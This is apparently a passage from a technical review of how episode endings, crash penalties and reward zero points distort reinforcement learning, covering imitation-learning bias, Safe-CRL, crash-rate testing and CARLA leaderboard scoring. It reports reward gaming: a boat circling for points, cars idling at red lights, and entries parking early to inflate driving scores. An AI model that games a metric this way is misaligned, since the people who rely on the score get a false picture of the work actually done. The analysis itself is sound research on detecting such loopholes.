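Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, calculate how strong this bias can be. They assume a perfect discriminator that gives a reward of R for an expert step and 0 otherwise. An agent can copy the expert until it is one step from the goal, then alternate between wrong and right steps forever. Looping like this gives a higher return than finishing whenever the discount factor, gamma, is above about 0.618. When gamma is 0.99, finishing adds R to the return, while looping adds about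 50R.

Kostrikov and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2018, in a method called Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC). As Jena and colleagues describe it, DAC adds an absorbing state, which the agent enters at the end of an episode and never leaves. The discriminator learns a reward for that state from the expert's episodes, just as it does for ordinary states. If the learned reward is R_a, ending the episode adds

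γR_a / (1 − γ)

to the final reward, instead of zero. With gamma at 0.99, that is 99 times R_a.

Such a large sum causes a new problem when an episode can end in either success or failure. Every ending leads to the same absorbing state, so an agent that falls into lava can collect the same reward as one that reaches the goal. Jena and colleagues suggest a "neutral" reward instead, log D − log(1 − D), which is positive for steps that look like the expert's and negative for the rest.

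The comparison used five small grid tasks. In Empty and DoorKey, the episode ends early only when the agent reaches the goal. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends it, but only the red one counts as a success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent must open the red door before the blue one, and opening the blue door ends the episode even if the red door is still closed. In DistShift, reaching either the goal or the lava ends it. The table gives success rates over three training runs.

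| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Same negative reward on every step | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| DAC | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Neutral | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

The agent in the third row received no information from the expert, yet it solved Empty every time because reaching the goal was the only way to stop losing reward. A researcher who tested an imitation method only on Empty could mistake that result for successful imitation.

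The evidence against DAC is weaker because Jena and colleagues wrote their own on-policy version, whereas the original reused old experience, and they used only three runs. Their argument for the neutral reward also assumes a perfect discriminator. Early in training, a real discriminator can easily recognise most of the agent's steps, so the neutral reward will be negative nearly everywhere and may also encourage the agent to end episodes early.

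*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) tests for the bias directly with a much smaller task, which has three states and a limit of ten steps. The agent moves from the first state to the second, where it can either go back or enter a terminal state. In one version, EarlyTerm+, every step earns 1, so the agent should keep moving back and forth. In the other, EarlyTerm−, every step earns −1, so the agent should enter the terminal state as soon as it can. An unbiased method passes both versions, but one that always prolongs episodes, or always ends them, passes only one.

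Freire and colleagues ran three implementations of the same algorithm, generative adversarial imitation learning, with 15 training runs each. Two implementations matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. The third did the reverse. The bias depended on the implementation, so a published score for "the algorithm" could reflect either bias. On a walking benchmark, where staying upright is most of the task, an implementation that prolongs episodes would look better than it is.

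They also tested a method that learns rewards from comparisons between pairs of short clips. All the clips had the same length, and the software did not account for some of them ending the episode, so every clip had the same score. The learned reward therefore stayed at its random starting point, and the method's results ranged from expert to random.

### Lowering the value of an ending

Kobayashi, whose pendulum experiments showed that learning can collapse when all rewards are negative, changes the target instead of the reward. When an episode ends, the new target is

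r + γV(s′) − U,

where the deduction U is never negative. It grows with the difference between V(s′) and V(s), and with the difference between V(s) and r / (1 − γ), which is the value of earning r for ever. With gamma at 0.99 and the default setting, U is about an eighth of the two differences added together. An ending in a steady state, such as a time limit, should produce a small deduction, and a sudden failure a larger one.

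On the double pendulum with negative rewards, the new target raised the two algorithms' average returns from about 36 to about 6,020 and 8,130. But with positive rewards in a second simulator, the new target lowered one algorithm's average return from about 8,340 to 5,980, though the runs varied widely.

Kobayashi also trained a real robot with five joints to swing from a bar. The reward was always negative, and an episode ended in failure if any motor drew more than one ampere. With the usual target, the robot learned to fail as fast as possible. When the code ignored the ending and bootstrapped anyway, the robot kept overloading its motors, because the reward did not depend on current. Only the new target produced synchronised swinging. The reversal therefore appeared on hardware as well as in simulation, though with only three trials per method.

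The method is less suitable for the inspection drone. Kobayashi's target is lower than it would be if the flight had continued, but it is not necessarily lower than r. If the network gives the wreck the same value as hovering beside the wire, the value of staying close settles at 150, which equals r / (1 − γ). Both differences are then zero, and the crash carries no penalty. If the network valued the wreck at zero, the target would be about −17, a little harsher than the usual 1.5. Unlike a target of r, the deduction depends on whether the network can distinguish a wreck from a working drone.

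### When a method discards the chance of survival

Some agents learn to reach goals without a reward function. Contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL) takes a state and action from an earlier run and treats a state the agent reached later in that run as a goal the action led to. A critic network learns to score these combinations above ones whose goals come from other runs. An actor network learns to choose actions that the critic scores highly for a given goal.

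Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Arrive and Survive*, show that this procedure loses track of crashes. CRL picks the state h steps ahead with probability (1 − γ)γ^(h−1). Over an endless run, these probabilities add up to 1. If only L valid states remain before a crash, they add up to

1 − γ^L.

Li and colleagues call this total the survival mass. Standard CRL picks only from the states before the crash, which rescales their total weight to 1. With gamma at 0.99, the effect is

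| States left before the crash | Survival mass | Excess weight in standard CRL |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.096 | 10.5 times |
| 100 | 0.634 | 1.6 times |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | None |

An action that leads to a goal and then a crash can therefore score as well as one that leads to the same goal and then a long, stable run. Early in training, when most runs are short, the agent may keep reinforcing behaviour that ends in a crash. Later it may rush to the goal and fall over when it arrives.

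The correct value of an action for a given goal is a product:

value = Z × (share of the surviving weight that falls on the goal).

Z is the expected survival mass after that action. For a drone hovering by the wire at the windy site, Z is about 0.83. Standard CRL distorts the share, because it rescales each run before averaging, and it leaves out Z altogether. Safe-CRL, the method that Li and colleagues propose, makes one correction for each error:

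- **In the critic:** it multiplies the loss for each example by 1 − γ^L, the survival mass of that run. This cancels the excess weight of short runs.
- **In the actor:** it adds log Z to the score. CRL scores are logarithms, so adding log Z multiplies the value by Z. If an action always leaves ten states before a crash, its score drops by 2.35. If it leaves 100, the drop is 0.46.

A small extra network estimates Z. For each training example, the software draws a number of steps H with the same probabilities as before, then labels the example 0 if the agent had failed by then and 1 otherwise. The method needs only a record of which runs ended in failure, not a penalty or cost signal.

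Li and colleagues tested Safe-CRL on 12 simulated tasks with a limit of 1,000 steps. They made falls more likely by reducing the ground friction for the walking robots and weakening the humanoid's motors. For the Ant and the humanoid, the episode ended if the robot fell or, in the Pitfall tasks, entered a hazard. The Point and Car robots failed if they entered an obstacle or hazard. Each cell in the table gives the results for standard CRL first and Safe-CRL second, averaged over five training runs.

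| Task | Steps survived | Steps at the goal | Episodes reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 555 → 632 | 1.9 → 2.0 | 82% → 83% |
| Car Goal | 465 → 550 | 2.2 → 2.4 | 74% → 80% |
| Ant Goal | 422 → 911 | 277 → 684 | 87% → 81% |
| Ant H-Maze | 587 → 796 | 391 → 413 | 58% → 54% |
| Ant Cross Maze | 426 → 785 | 216 → 314 | 56% → 46% |
| Ant Big Maze | 300 → 768 | 122 → 371 | 62% → 52% |
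| Ant Big Pitfall | 295 → 821 | 117 → 452 | 73% → 63% |
| Ant Hardest Pitfall | 491 → 847 | 109 → 348 | 42% → 51% |
| Humanoid Goal | 146 → 386 | 22 → 266 | 61% → 79% |
| Humanoid U-Maze | 130 → 374 | 0.6 → 200 | 6% → 32% |
| Humanoid Loop Pitfall | 121 → 638 | 14 → 493 | 54% → 68% |
| Humanoid Big Pitfall | 112 → 647 | 8 → 474 | 31% → 67% |

(The goal moves as soon as the Point or Car robot reaches it, which is why their times at the goal are so short.)

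Safe-CRL survived longer and spent more time at the goal than standard CRL on every task, although the gains in goal time were small for Point Goal, Car Goal and Ant H-Maze. On five of the six Ant tasks, it reached the goal in fewer episodes than standard CRL did. Li and colleagues point out that time at the goal still rose on those tasks, so the robots did not survive simply by staying away from it. But standard CRL would be the better choice on those five tasks for an operator who needs the robot to touch the goal only once and does not mind a fall afterwards. The humanoid is also still far from safe, with average survival of between 374 and 647 steps out of 1,000 on its four tasks.

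Correcting the actor improved survival much more than correcting the critic. On Humanoid Goal, in a separate test with smaller networks, survival rose from 114 steps to 146 with the critic's correction alone, to 397 with the actor's alone, and to 413 with both. Over-weighting short runs is an error, but leaving out Z did much more damage. The two corrections together added only about 3% to the training time.

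Safe-CRL counts the future lost in a crash but adds no penalty for damage. At the windy site, this would reduce the value of hovering near the wire by about 17%, the same implicit penalty that was too small to keep the drone away under its original reward. Li and colleagues tried multiplying log Z by 5, which generally lengthened survival but had mixed effects on reaching goals. They kept the weight at 1 because the derivation requires it.

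If the drawn number of steps runs past the time limit, the software counts the agent as having survived. Ten steps before the limit, about 90% of draws run past it, so the estimate of Z can be too high. The critic's weight can instead be too low, because it shrinks towards the time limit just as it does towards a crash. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they don't correct for cut-off runs. They also note that Safe-CRL does not handle harm that leaves the episode running, and that it explores some parts of the space poorly.

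### Tests to run before training

All but the last two of these tests take a few minutes, and none needs a fully trained agent. The numbers are for the inspection drone with gamma at 0.99.

1. Pass one crash to the update code, with the next state's value fixed at 100. The target should be 1.5 without a penalty, or −9,899.5 with the penalty of 9,901. If it is 99 higher, the code is treating the crash as a time limit.
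2. Pass it one time limit at a safe distance, with the same fixed value. The target should be 100. If it is 1, the code is treating the time limit as a crash.
3. Make the drone crash on step 1,000, so that both signals are on. The crash should take priority.
4. At a time limit, check that s′ is the last state of the old flight and not the first state of the next one.
5. Print the reward for a crash after all scaling, clipping and bonuses, at the point where the learning algorithm receives it.
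6. Hold the policy fixed at the windy site and let the code learn its value. The cautious policy should settle near 100 and the close one near 125. A value of 150 for the close policy means that crashes cost nothing, and 91 for the cautious one means that time limits count as crashes.
7. If the reward comes from demonstrations or comparisons, run both EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−. The method has to pass both.

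## Testing the trained policy for crashes and loopholes

Training can produce a bad policy even when the reward is sound and the update code is correct, because it may settle on behaviour that nobody thought to analyse. Engineers therefore also have to test the finished policy, and its return is a poor measure of how often it crashes. At the calm site, for example, the inspection drone that hovers by the wire earns a higher return than the cautious one but crashes on nearly one flight in ten.

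### What to record besides return

The share of flights that end in a crash depends on how long the flights are. At the windy site, the close policy crashes on 18% of 100-step flights and 86.5% of 1,000-step flights, although its crash risk is 0.2% per step in both cases. Dividing the number of crashes by the steps, hours or kilometres flown gives a rate that doesn't depend on flight length.

Driving score and collisions per route can rank policies differently. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of a driving policy on 20 long routes in the CARLA simulator. The original version, TransFuser++, learned by imitating an expert. The others also receive an estimate of collision risk, which a separate module computes from recent video. The collisions per route below are calculated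 from the published distances and rates. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced by a factor for infractions.

| Version | Distance driven | Collisions per km | Collisions per route | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.9 km | 1.65 | 8.1 | 4.44 |
| With a noisy risk estimate | 89.9 km | 1.87 | 8.4 | 4.44 |
| With a sharper risk estimate | 104.3 km | 1.61 | 8.4 | 5.07 |
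| Same, trained from scratch | 111.5 km | 1.58 | 8.8 | 4.88 |

The car in the last row has the most collisions per route but the fewest per kilometre, because it drove further before getting stuck or running out of time. The first two rows have the same driving score, so the score alone doesn't show that the second car collides 14% more often per kilometre.

A crash rate per step can also mislead if the policy spends most of its time somewhere safe. At the windy site, the drone that keeps its distance for 797 steps and then moves close for the last 203 has a crash rate of about 0.035% per step flown, but 0.2% per step near the wire. The rate near the wire is the one to use when estimating crashes on a job with more close work.

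Averaging the time to a crash over only the flights that crashed understates survival time, because it leaves out every flight still in the air at the time limit. With 1,000-step flights, the close policy averages about 344 steps at the windy site and 492 at the calm one, which makes the calm site look only slightly safer. Without a time limit, the drone would last 500 steps on average at the windy site and 10,000 at the calm one. Dividing the total steps flown across all flights by the number of crashes gives the right average at both sites.

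Near misses happen more often than crashes, so a short test can detect a change in them. For the drone, an engineer might count the steps spent within half a metre of the wire. The nuPlan driving benchmark, as Jaeger and colleagues describe it, includes time to collision in its score and sets the whole score to zero if the car collides. But a near-miss count is useful only insofar as it predicts crashes, so it should supplement the crash count rather than replace it. A single strong gust can carry the drone into the wire without any near miss beforehand, and in the *SafeExplorer* experiments, robots that stayed within their limit on time outside a safe region still fell often.

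Tests must also measure task success, since a drone that never takes off never crashes. Success rates can also reveal failures that an average score hides. Bench2Drive is a set of 220 CARLA routes of about 150 metres, each with one hazard, and a car succeeds on a route only if it finishes without an infraction. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) report an average driving score of 84 for their version of TransFuser++ but a success rate of 67%, which means the car failed on one route in three. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) point out in *PlanT 2.0* that success rates, in turn, don't reflect how bad a failure was. Li and colleagues recorded survival, time at the goal and goals reached separately for Safe-CRL, which revealed the trade-off between them.

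### How many clean flights are enough

Suppose a policy crashes with probability p on each flight. The chance that n flights all go well is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So

p ≈ 3 / n.

The rule of three says that if a policy completes n flights without a crash, the 95% upper confidence limit on its crash rate is about 3/n. After 3,000 flights without a crash, an engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the crash rate is at most 0.1% per flight. The 95% means that a policy with a higher crash rate would pass this test less than one time in twenty. It is not the probability that the policy is safe, which also depends on what the engineer believed before the test.

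Thirty flights without a crash put an upper limit of 10% on the crash rate. The close policy crashes on 9.5% of flights at the calm site, so it would pass a 30-flight test about once in twenty attempts.

The rule also works per step. The operator who considers a crash as bad as losing 10,000 steps of inspection should allow close flying only where the crash rate is below 0.005% per step. Showing that the rate is this low takes 60,000 steps near the wire without a crash, or 60 full flights. At the third site, where the true rate is 0.001% and close flying is the right choice, a test of that length has a 45% chance of including at least one crash and so failing to show that the site is acceptable. One crash raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. A test that allows for one crash therefore needs about 95,000 steps. The engineer has to choose that length before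 starting, because extending a test in response to a bad result invalidates the calculation.

Suppose that a drunk teenage driver has one collision every 2,000 km. A self-driving car would have to cover about 6,000 km on real roads without a collision to show that it does no worse. With the factor of 37 that Knox and colleagues used for alcohol, showing that it matches a sober teenager would take more than 200,000 km. Deaths are far rarer than collisions, so testing for them would take much longer. The 20 routes that Koran and colleagues used add up to about 250 km, and completing them all without a collision would show only that the car collides no more than once in 83 km.

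The rule assumes that nobody changes or selects the policy after seeing the results. If an engineer tests twenty policies that are each exactly at the limit, on average one will pass, and it would be wrong to report that one as safe. The rule also assumes that the flights are independent and that test conditions match those in service. A thousand flights in one afternoon's wind are much weaker evidence of safety than a thousand spread over a year.

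The last condition is the hardest to meet. Gerstenecker and colleagues' planner, PlanT 2.0, had a driving score of 74.7 on a benchmark of medium-length CARLA routes, against 73 for the rule-based expert it learned from. They then altered the scenes by hand. When they moved a set of roadworks into the opposite lane, the planner still swerved as if they were in its own lane. When they removed the traffic cones but left the warning sign in the road, it did not react. Running more of the ordinary test routes would not have revealed this, because the simulator's roadworks always have cones. On the long validation routes, leaving the test town out of the training data cut the planner's score from 28.6 to 13.4 (on a version of the driving score explained below).

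Noise also makes it hard to compare two policies. Zimmerlin and colleagues found that the scores of identical cars submitted repeatedly to a public leaderboard could differ by more than one point, when the best scores were below seven. To handle this, Koran and colleagues averaged three runs on each route and then compared versions route by route, so that differences in route difficulty cancelled out. The system scored 0.63 points higher with the sharper risk estimate than with the original, and a gain that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. This test accounts for variation between routes, but not for variation between training runs of the same system.

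### Points for crashing and points for waiting

Counting crashes will not reveal every fault in a reward function. Some policies score well by doing something pointless, and whether they also crash depends on what the score leaves out.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, a boat in the video game CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish a race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none directly for progress. The trained agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and travelled the wrong way, but the agent still scored about 20% more than human players on average.

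The boat could keep circling the lagoon because its collisions didn't end the race or lose it enough points to matter. If a collision had ended the episode, the agent would have lost the chance to score on later laps, which would have given it a reason to circle without hitting anything. It would still have had no reason to finish, because termination and crash penalties don't fix the missing reward for completing the course.

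OpenAI had included the game in a set of internal benchmarks, assuming that a high score meant good racing. Recording whether the boat finished the race would have exposed the problem on the first run.

The reward for Roach, one of the driving planners that Jaeger and colleagues retrained, has a loophole that does not involve collisions. It includes a term for driving at the right speed, which is zero at a red light, so a car stopped there earns the full reward for speed. Lights in CARLA are often red for a long time and green only briefly, and some of the trained cars learned to stay still through the green and wait for the next red.

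At a hypothetical light that is red for 40 seconds and green for 10, a car that never moves has the right speed 80% of the time. A car that drives on has to match its target speed more than 80% of the time to earn more from the speed term, and it also risks a collision that ends the episode. Most policies cannot do this early in training. Jaeger and colleagues report that many training runs eventually got past this stage, but the trained cars still approached green lights more slowly than usual, presumably because this made them more likely to catch the next red. Their reward is based on route completion and offers only 100 points in total, so a car cannot collect more by waiting.

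A waiting car has few collisions and a respectable return. Its route completion and journey time give it away.

### Stopping before the next infraction

In the CARLA Leaderboard, a public contest for self-driving software, the flaw was in the score used to rank entrants. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* defines the driving score as the percentage of a route completed multiplied by a penalty factor. The factor starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.50 for each pedestrian hit, 0.60 for each vehicle hit, 0.65 for each fixed object hit and 0.70 for each red light run.

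The routes are long, with around 100 staged hazards each. A car that hits another vehicle at one hazard in ten has ten collisions if it finishes the route, and scores 100 × 0.6^10, or 0.6 points. If it stops halfway, it has five collisions and scores 3.9. If it stops after a fifth of the route, it has two and scores 7.2.

Zimmerlin and colleagues worked out the best place to stop. Let L be the length of the route in kilometres and x the share of it that the car completes. Let I be the factor by which infractions multiply the score per kilometre, at the car's usual rate. A car that hits one vehicle per kilometre and does nothing else wrong has I = 0.6. The score is then approximately

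S(x) = 100x × I^(xL).

Differentiating with respect to x gives

100 × I^(xL) × (1 + xL ln I),

which is zero when

xL = 1 / ln(1/I).

The left side is the distance driven, so the best stopping distance depends only on how often the car commits infractions, not on the length of the route. If that distance is longer than the route, the car should finish. Stopping early therefore pays when

I < e^(−1/L).

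Zimmerlin and colleagues give the threshold as 0.907, based on their estimate of the route length, L = 10.295 km. The threshold rises with route length, and would be about 0.51 on a 1.5 km route and about 0.92 on the 12.4 km validation routes. On a route of any length, a car whose only infractions are hitting other vehicles gains by stopping early if it expects more than about two such collisions over the whole route.

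They estimated I at 0.43 for their own car, which gives a best distance of 1.18 km, or 11.5% of the route. In practice, they set the target speed to zero after 1.5 km, using the speed sensor to measure the distance. The route ends after a car does nothing for 180 simulated seconds, and the car keeps its score. Stopping that early also avoids the penalty for driving too slowly, which the leaderboard applies only each time a car completes a quarter of the route.

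Zimmerlin and colleagues list these results on the secret test routes:

| Entry | Driving score | Route completed | Penalty factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarLLaVA | 6.9 | 18.1% | 0.42 |
| TransFuser++, filtered training data | 5.6 | 11.8% | 0.47 |
| TransFuser++, all training data | 5.2 | 11.3% | 0.48 |
| Kyber-E2E | 3.5 | 8.5% | 0.50 |
| LRM | 1.2 | 9.6% | 0.31 |

They conclude from the low completion rates that all the good entries used some form of early stopping, "either explicitly or implicitly". The table alone cannot prove this, because a car that gets stuck after a kilometre looks much the same as one that parks on purpose. But the penalty factors fit the explanation. Stopping at the best point gives a factor of 1/e, or 0.37, whatever the car's infraction rate, and the entries range from 0.31 to 0.50. The CARLA organisers also confirmed the practice, writing that participants had worked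 out over time that ending the simulation early scored better than attempting the whole route.

The clearest evidence comes from running the same car with and without an early stop. Stopping early raised the score but did not make the car drive any better. On the validation routes, TransFuser++ completed 68.5% of the distance and scored 0.96 when it drove as far as it could. With the early stop, it completed 11.5% and scored 5.10. When Zimmerlin and colleagues left the validation town out of the training data, the early stop raised the score from 1.08 to 3.73.

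CARLA changed the penalty factor in version 2.1 of the leaderboard, from March 2025. According to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, it is now

P = 1 / (1 + Σ c × number of infractions),

where the sum runs over the types of infraction and c is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.70 for a vehicle, 0.60 for a fixed object and 0.40 for a red light. If a car's infractions add k to the sum per kilometre, its score after a share x of the route is about

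100x / (1 + kLx).

The slope of this curve is 100 / (1 + kLx)², which is always positive, so a car with a steady infraction rate always scores higher by driving further, though the gain may be small. With 1.6 vehicle collisions per kilometre on a 12.4 km route, the formula gives about 4.5 points for stopping at 1.5 km, 6.3 for stopping halfway and 6.7 for finishing.

CARLA says that early stopping "will no longer be valid". That is right if infractions occur at a steady rate, but not if the car can predict a difficult stretch. Suppose it has driven 80% of a route without an infraction and can stop with 80 points. Finishing cleanly gives 100 points, and finishing with one vehicle collision gives 59. The car scores more on average by stopping if the chance of a collision is above 49%. Under the old formula the threshold was 50%, so the change makes very little difference to a car that is near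 the end of a route without an infraction.

The new formula also penalises each successive crash less than the one before. Under version 2.0, every vehicle collision took away 40% of the remaining score. Under version 2.1, the first takes away 41% and the eleventh only 8%, so a car that has already hit ten vehicles loses little by hitting another. Koran and colleagues point out that collisions also lower the score indirectly, because they often leave the car blocked and so reduce the distance it completes. This limits the problem as long as crashed cars tend to get stuck.

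Penalty factors are higher under the new formula, and CARLA advises against comparing scores across the two versions. Koran and colleagues used version 2.1 without early stopping.

Zimmerlin and colleagues had proposed a different fix, a normalised driving score that multiplies the percentage of the route completed by I, the penalty per kilometre, instead of by the penalty for the whole trip. At a steady infraction rate, this score rises linearly with distance, and frequent crashes lower it heavily however far the vehicle drives. To keep results in a similar range to the old ones, they also cut every penalty factor to a fifth, so the factor for a vehicle collision is 0.12. TransFuser++ then scores 4.94 when it drives as far as it can, while multiplying the published averages gives only about 2 for the version that stops. Gerstenecker and colleagues adopted this score for the long validation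 routes, and PlanT 2.0's fall from 28.6 to 13.4 was measured with it.

### Changing one thing in a bad run

Knox and colleagues suggest a simple test for loopholes. The tester calculates the return of a run in which the policy does something undesirable, then changes the run as little as possible to remove that behaviour and recalculates the return. If the original run scores higher, the reward function probably has a loophole.

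The early-stopping experiment was a version of this test with real runs, and the bad version scored higher, 5.10 to 0.96. For the boat, the edited run leaves the lagoon and finishes the race, and human players' scores suggest it would earn less than the original run. For the waiting car, the edited run sets off when the light turns green.

When the undesirable behaviour is risking a crash rather than crashing, the test has to compare average returns over many flights. Suppose the inspection drone has the full crash penalty of 9,901 and makes one lucky close flight at the calm site. That flight earns 1,500, while the edited flight at a safe distance earns 1,000, so comparing the two would wrongly indicate a loophole. Averaged over many flights, without discounting, the close policy earns about 485 once the penalty is included, and the cautious policy still earns 1,000.

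Someone also has to notice the bad behaviour. Knox and colleagues warn that this can be hard with a subtle loophole, which may limit a policy's performance without dominating it. They found no blatant loopholes in the driving papers they surveyed, perhaps because the designers had removed the obvious ones while tuning their rewards by trial and error. They did find a mild case in which a racing car took poor lines through corners, partly because its reward favoured the centre of the track, as its designers acknowledged.

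Knox and colleagues object to the terms "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" because they "implicitly and unfairly blame the agent" for correctly optimising a flawed objective. Nothing in the boat's reward indicated that the race mattered. An engineer who thinks the agent is cheating may change the algorithm when the reward needs correcting.

The leaderboard case is different because the entrants who programmed cars to park after 1.5 km knew what the contest was for. CARLA says such strategies go "against the spirit of the leaderboard". Zimmerlin and colleagues reply, in effect, that the metric forced entrants to stop early to stay competitive, and they published the flaw with a fix. Even here, changing the formula did more good than blaming the entrants would have.

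### Where zero lies on the reward scale

An agent may also end its episodes early, or do anything to avoid ending them, merely because of where the reward's zero point is set. This is the general lesson of the theorems by Martin and colleagues on certain and immediate death. If rewards run from 0 to 1, subtracting 1 from them changes death from the worst outcome to the best, because the value of death stays at zero.

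The theorems assume that the agent knows its environment exactly, that rewards are bounded, and that at least one available action has a nonzero value. Such agents would also need more computation than any machine could perform, and Martin and colleagues caution that real agents may behave differently.

For actions that are merely risky, the preference can reverse even when every reward is positive. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example in which the agent chooses on each step between a safe action with a reward of 1 and a perilous one with a reward of 2. The perilous action has a 50% chance of ending the run before its reward arrives. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 on the first step, 1/4 on the second, and so on. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1, and always choosing the perilous one is worth 2/3.

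Subtracting a constant c from both rewards changes the two values to 1 − c and (2 − c)/3, which are equal when c is 0.5. When c is 0.6, the rewards are 0.4 and 1.4, and the perilous policy ranks first with a value of 0.47 against 0.40. The timing of the reward can also change the ranking. If the agent collected its reward before dying, as the inspection drone does, the perilous policy would be worth 4/3 with the original rewards and would rank first without any subtraction.

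Martin and colleagues saw a possible use for the effect, because an agent with negative rewards might destroy itself as soon as it became capable enough, before it could threaten people. They admit that such an agent would itself be dangerous and that giving it a safe way to end itself would be difficult. The ring-road car illustrates the concern on a small scale, since it learned to collide early as the quickest way to end the episode.

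Martin and colleagues studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and gives more weight to the simpler ones. Some of these hypotheses assign probabilities to the next observation that add up to less than 1. In their 2016 paper, Martin and colleagues interpreted the shortfall as the agent's chance of dying. The main reply comes from Wyeth and from Hutter, who also co-wrote the 2016 paper. They argue that the shortfall could equally well mean that the hypothesis has stopped making predictions, and they know of no strong argument that it tends to match a real chance of death.

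Alternatively, the agent can treat the missing probability as ignorance and assume the worst continuation that the rewards allow. If the lowest possible reward is 0, that continuation gives 0 for ever, and every policy has the same value as when the missing probability is treated as death. If rewards run from −1 to 0, it gives −1 for ever, so the agent no longer treats the missing probability as an escape from negative rewards. Shifting all the rewards shifts the worst case by the same amount, so where zero lies no longer affects which policy the agent prefers.

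Assuming the worst does not always make the agent more careful. In the example with the perilous action, the lowest reward is 1, so the agent would assume it keeps receiving 1 after the gap. The perilous policy is then worth 4/3, and the agent takes the risk. Wyeth and Hutter also concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst.

Their reply concerns how an idealised agent should interpret gaps in its beliefs. An ordinary training program has no such gap, because a crash ends the episode and the code sets the value of everything afterwards to zero. Kobayashi's pendulum experiments used the same convention, and learning succeeded with positive rewards but collapsed with negative ones. Whether rewards are above or below zero therefore still matters to people who train drones and cars.

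Martin and colleagues also considered an AIXI agent that has to learn how dangerous the world is. They proved that, under their assumptions, its estimate of the chance of dying on the path it actually takes falls to zero in the long run, however dangerous that path is. Each time the agent survives a risk, it shifts its belief towards a version of the world in which that risk does not exist. Only observing its own death could reverse this shift, and it can never observe that. It can still believe that actions it has never taken, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

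Suppose a drone with no resets flies close to a wire that is initially judged equally likely to be harmless or to carry a crash risk of 0.2% per step. If the drone survives 1,000 close steps, the estimated chance that the wire is dangerous falls to only 12%. But if the wire is dangerous, 86.5% of the drones flying close to it will have crashed by then. Engineers who test a whole fleet can avoid this error because they also see the crashes, provided their records include the flights whose data never came back.
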